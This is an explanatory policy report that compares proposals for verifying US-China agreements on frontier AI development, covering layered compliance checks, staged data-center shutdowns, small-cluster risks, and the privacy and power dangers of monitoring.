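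*AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans in every way). The two countries delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and allow dozens of companies to catch up with the leaders. Larsen, Dean and their co-authors present this as a recommendation, not a prediction. They wrote it as a detailed story because they think most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to describe exactly how they would succeed.

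The newest design is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on November 24 by Chinese and Western researchers. It discusses how to turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. It divides the checks into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, and presents them as complementary. Judging by their names, the approaches differ in what the verifier relies on. Oversight would presumably include inspections and audits, which depend on access to people and places. Proofs depend on mathematics, and infrastructure such as network taps depends on equipment that both sides have examined.

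| Design | What it would verify | What it relies on | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Rules on work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months | Several layers of checks that fail for different reasons | Smaller-scale work, and whether the rule is a good one |
| Harack and colleagues | Rules on computation in data centers, including small and military ones | A data center that both sides secure together | Most kinds of enforcement |
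| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Three example policy goals | Governments that give inspectors enough access to make up for missing technology | A dependable way to find secret data centers |
| *AI 2040* | Guardrails on a slow, shared approach to superintelligence | Complete publication of AI research | Secrecy for research, which it gives up on purpose |
| Shih and colleagues | Specific claims derived from broader goals | A combination of oversight, proofs and infrastructure | A final choice of arrangements, which needs more research and testing |

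The designs differ most in how they treat secrets. Baker et al. and Harack et al. try to check compliance without revealing how a company trains its models. *AI 2040* proposes publishing the research, which would leave fewer secrets to protect but require much more of companies and governments.

### The six layers

Baker and colleagues define a layer as a set of checks that could, if fully developed, verify compliance on its own. Each layer must therefore cover all four of their claims, from the accuracy of declared work to the absence of hidden clusters.

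| Layer | What it examines | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The work a chip does, as recorded by the chip | The most detailed view | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data that passes between chips | Could be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
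| Analog sensors | Physical signs such as power use, compared with declared work | Could be added to existing chips | Needs new sensors and trusted clusters for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programs | What employees know and choose to report | Simple and almost ready to use | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Simple, with precedents | Employees may lie without being caught |
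| National intelligence | Anything that agents, hacking and intercepted messages reveal | May not need the other side's cooperation | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

If each of six layers catches only 30% of breaches and the layers fail independently, a breach escapes all six with a probability of 0.7⁶, or about 12%, so together they catch 88%. A single layer would have to be almost three times as good to match that, and it would be more fragile, because one unknown flaw could make it worthless. Losing one of the six layers completely would lower the total only to 83%.

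Using several layers of verification also helps when the two sides distrust different things. China may reject a report signed by an Nvidia chip but accept readings from a sensor that its own engineers helped build. The verifier doesn't need to decide in advance which layer is sound, as long as a cheater can't defeat all of them.

However, some of the layers share equipment. The network taps and analog sensors would both send their data to small trusted clusters for analysis, and the chips' own records might go there too. If someone corrupted the clusters' software, all three technical layers could fail at once, leaving only the three that depend on people, which would catch at most 66% of breaches. Using separate clusters with independently written software would reduce this risk.

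Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address every problem they identified, but many of the technologies exist only as proposals. They expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until those layers have had much more research and testing. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but Harack and colleagues consider them too unreliable and too hard to secure for an agreement to depend on them alone. If governments needed an agreement quickly, they would have to choose a rule simple enough to check mostly with people.

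### Agreements that states could verify now

To avoid being too optimistic, Harack and colleagues make four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency.
- Algorithms may improve quickly, so a given amount of compute will produce much more capable models.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
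- Future treaties may have to apply detailed rules even to that secret work.

The first two assumptions mean that checking only the largest sites won't be enough. The other two mean that a state can't solve the problem of secrecy by exempting its military. A system that works under all four should also work if some of them are wrong.

They then rate different kinds of agreement:

| Kind of agreement | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious work? |
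|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Work together on an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to an emergency in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data centers | Apply rules to the computations inside them | No | Yes |
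| Regulate weapons | Apply rules to weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits arise because a state that sends knowledge or chips has to accept the risk that the receiver will misuse them. Verification can confirm, for example, that the chips arrived, but it can't fully control what the receiver does with them later.

The biggest change is in the regulation of data centers, for which Harack and colleagues describe two approaches. One uses security features that some AI chips already have, and the other uses new network devices that record all traffic as fingerprints. In both, the operator later proves what it did by using a neutral data center that the two countries build and guard together. The network devices could take as little as several months of focused work, because they can use older, simpler chips that both sides know how to inspect. Adding new features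 to AI chips would take years, because companies would have to design and sell new chips and the old ones would have to go out of use.

The five-year estimate depends on a serious effort that hasn't begun, but the US and China could start sharing knowledge about AI risks in their dialogue immediately.

### Choosing a stage to control

A rule can apply when a developer trains a model, when someone adapts it, or when it answers users. Harack and colleagues explain that controls at earlier stages have wider effects but are less precise. For example, a request to find flaws in a computer network usually doesn't show whether the user wants to repair them or break in. A rule on training can keep the ability to find flaws out of the model or allow it, but can't allow it only for defenders. A state that wants to allow it only for defenders has to check how people use the model, which exposes much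 more about the users.

Strict control of a single stage may be enough for some purposes. Suppose a state secretly trains a model on 3,200 chips but needs 100,000 to run enough copies to speed up its industry. If only approved models can run on large clusters, the state can't use the secret model for most of what it was meant to do. This restriction would help much less if the state needed only a few copies, for example to design a weapon. The agreement would then have to prevent the training itself.

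Strict controls on training could make later checks easier. If inspectors could confirm that no model had learned how to build biological weapons, users wouldn't need close monitoring for that danger. If inspectors could also confirm that nobody had made extra copies of a model, they would know which sites to watch.

The method of enforcement also affects how much must be verified. A chip could require a license before starting a large job, so the verifier would review requests beforehand instead of searching for violations afterwards. But the verifier would then have to confirm that nobody could bypass the license requirement. Hardware that stops working when removed from its rack would discourage theft, but it would not stop the owner from misusing it in place.

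Negotiators also have to decide which hardware to include. Harack and colleagues suggest they might start with the most advanced chips and add older ones later. Many older chips lack the necessary security features, so they would need external devices. Including gaming chips would add a very large number of machines, most of them of little use for training large models.

The required level of certainty is another political choice. More certainty may cost money, slow computation, delay the agreement or reveal more secrets. States can adjust the level by changing how many inspections they carry out, how many records they sample or how many independent systems they build. Checks on staff are harder to adjust, because interviewers can't examine people as quickly as software can examine records.

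Harack and colleagues hope that having so many options will help negotiators find a combination that both sides accept, but it could also give them more to argue about. In the test ban talks of the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on even one number, the yearly quota of inspections.

### From closed data centers to approved work

Suppose the two countries agree to stop frontier training before most of the technical checks are ready. They could shut their large AI data centers at first and reopen them as the checks improve:

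| Stage | Permitted work | What needs proof | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | None at large AI sites | Known chips stay off, and no large hidden sites exist | Inspectors, seals, power readings, satellites, intelligence |
| First reopening | Serving approved models | The model is an approved one, and the chips do no other work | Network taps, repeated samples of work, limits on data flow, inspectors |
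| Later reopening | Approved training at licensed sites | The size and content of each run, and the results of safety tests | Several technical layers, with inspectors and staff interviews in support |

Harack and colleagues rate rules on data center computations as unverifiable today, but a shutdown is a much simpler rule to check. Inspectors only have to establish whether chips are running, not what they are computing. At the 1.4 kW per chip assumed earlier, a running site with 100,000 chips uses about 140 MW, and 3,200 chips doing forbidden work would account for only 3% of the site's power use. At a closed site that uses 1 MW for lights and security, the same 3,200 chips would add 4.5 MW, which would be obvious from the power meter.

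At this stage, physical access can replace much of the missing technology. Inspectors can disconnect the power and seal the switches, so they don't need signed reports from the chips. They can count the chips themselves and photograph the seals. Harack and colleagues would also monitor the entrances and use cameras, infrared detectors and microphones to detect tampering with the equipment. These tools need not reveal anything about past work on the chips.

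Hidden sites are the main weakness of the first stage, because finding them still depends on satellites, sales records and intelligence. The shutdown would make them slightly easier to find, because engineers and large shipments of chips could no longer be going to ordinary AI data centers.

Access also requires many inspectors. If the two countries had 500 large sites between them and each needed ten inspectors for round-the-clock coverage, the agreement would require 5,000 inspectors. The IAEA had about 280 in 2021. Fewer inspectors could cover closed sites once the seals and sensors were in place. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to do most of their work at the beginning and then return for equipment changes, random visits and specific suspicions.

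Idle chips are even more expensive. At $30,000 each, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion. If they last five years, keeping them off for a year wastes about $600 million. Companies would press their governments to reopen the sites, even if the checks weren't ready.

The governments could therefore make each reopening depend on a test of the checks rather than a date. In a trial data center, experts from both sides could try to hide forbidden work. If the checks caught all of 20 independent attempts, the governments could be 95% confident that the checks would catch more than 86% of similar attempts. To have the same confidence in a detection rate of at least 95%, they would need the checks to catch about 60 out of 60. The result would not cover methods the experts hadn't thought of. Harack and colleagues suggest offering prizes to outsiders who find flaws, which would widen the range of methods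 tested.

Access can still help after the first sites reopen. Serving users takes little outside bandwidth, so inspectors could remove most of a site's cables and check the remaining ones by eye. Some sites could run with no outside connection. For example, a hospital could send encrypted scans to such a site on a physical drive, with the key delivered separately, for an approved model to analyse. But inspectors can't see what a running rack is computing, so someone still has to check samples of its work, including training in the third stage.

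The governments also have to plan for what happens if the agreement fails. Closed data centers are easy to restart, and each country has most of its chips on its own territory. *AI 2040* includes "mutually assured compute destruction", a phrase that recalls nuclear deterrence and suggests that each side could destroy the other's chips if the agreement collapsed. This threat could discourage a country from leaving, but it might also tempt a worried country to strike first.

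Harack and colleagues consider an arrangement that might reduce that temptation. Each country would develop models only in large data centers at known locations and could run finished models in movable containers. A country that left the agreement would put its development sites at risk, but an attacker couldn't expect to destroy all of the containers. Inspectors would have to check the containers before the country moved them to secret locations, and would need some way to monitor them afterwards.

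### If small clusters become enough

Checks designed to detect thousands of chips will miss a dangerous model that needs only 50. At the rate of improvement assumed earlier, a run that takes 3,200 chips today would take 50 in six years. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to large-scale work so that it doesn't intrude on ordinary computing.

One response is to also check smaller sites. Harack and colleagues prepared for this with their first two assumptions, but lowering the threshold would bring more companies and more secrets under inspection. Chips might also move into offices and laboratories that nobody thinks of as data centers.

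Another response is to slow down the research that makes small clusters more powerful. Under the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training, but people could keep using current, safe AI systems. However, small experiments are hard to detect and a new idea may need no chips, so the verifier would depend heavily on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

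*AI 2040* proposes publishing the research instead. Inspectors would then know how efficient current methods were and could set the threshold to match. They would no longer need a wide margin for secret methods, provided nobody withheld research.

Publishing research helps the verifier set the right limit, but a secret project could use the published methods too. If they were four times as efficient as the project's own, 800 hidden chips could do the work of 3,200, making each hidden chip more dangerous. Publishing works best if there are few hidden chips and most of the danger comes from companies racing in secret. Restricting research makes more sense if hidden chips are common and the restriction works.

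With either approach, an agreement based on counting chips can only delay a dangerous model, and the countries would have to use that time to find other protections.

### Dangers of verification

Baker and colleagues warn that a system for monitoring every large AI data center could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and give too much power to whoever controls it.

Even sensors that don't read data can leak it. Harack and colleagues cite work showing that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can reveal data from a chip that uses confidential computing. Readings averaged over a longer period are much safer, but they make short forbidden jobs harder to detect. Precisely timed recordings of sound or radio signals could reveal the location of a military data center. Harack and colleagues propose keeping such recordings inside the neutral data center and releasing only the result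 of the check. They also advise states to build AI sites away from secret military equipment, so that inspectors see less of it.

New verification equipment gives attackers more ways into data centers. When Harack and colleagues wrote their report, they believed that no civilian AI data center could withstand a serious attack by a capable state. They argue that building a verification system could still improve security, because it would give both countries a reason to examine every connection. That is plausible only if the countries fix the flaws they find before relying on the system.

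The danger of concentrated power is greatest when a verification tool can also switch chips off. Whoever issued the licenses could stop a rival's hospitals, companies and army from using AI. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Suppose there are three key-holders, and each has an independent 10% chance of approving an unjustified shutdown and a 10% chance of blocking a justified one:

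| Approvals needed | Chance of an unjustified shutdown | Chance of blocking a justified one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 27% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27% |

Requiring two approvals gives the best balance in this example. But the key-holders must be independent, which would be hard to arrange if two of them were allies of the same country. A verification system without a remote switch avoids this problem and leaves enforcement to governments.

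*AI 2040* would compare these dangers with those of having no agreement. It predicts that if a company in the race controlled a superintelligent system, a tiny group of people would hold unprecedented power. A monitoring system could be safer than that outcome and still need strict limits. Baker and colleagues would confine monitoring to large clusters and use methods that show whether a rule was kept without revealing anything else.

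### Checking computation but not decisions

These designs can confirm how many operations a training run used or which model answered a request. They are much less useful for checking how people decide what to do with the results. An agreement might require a national regulator to stop a release when a model fails a safety test. Verification could show that the test was genuine, but not that the regulator was free to act on it.

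*Local detours on a narrow path* examines this problem in China, where regulators may lack the independence, power or incentive to enforce national law consistently, let alone a treaty. It argues that full independence is unrealistic there but that competence, transparency and oversight are achievable. Its evidence is China's civil nuclear industry, where the IAEA inspects alongside Chinese agencies that belong to Party-led ministries.

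The nuclear example shows that foreign inspectors can work in China without an independent national regulator. It is weaker evidence for AI, because China, as a recognized nuclear-weapon state, chooses which facilities to offer for inspection. An AI agreement might have to cover companies and military laboratories that China considers too important to open. The United States could be just as reluctant, and its government can also pressure companies and regulators.

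Negotiators can avoid part of the verification problem by writing rules about actions that leave evidence. A rule that "no site may serve a model that has failed this test" is easier to check than a rule that "regulators must give proper weight to test results", because inspectors can compare the model in use with the list of models that passed. The first rule still requires a fair test and someone to decide what counts as a pass. The two countries could choose the test and judge the results jointly, but they would then have to settle their disagreements before every release.

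The Shenzhen agreement on military AI is a rule about decisions, and Harack and colleagues rate the verification of such weapons rules as "very limited" today. An inspector could watch an exercise in which an officer approved every strike, but the army could later change the software so that the same weapon no longer waited for approval, without changing its appearance.
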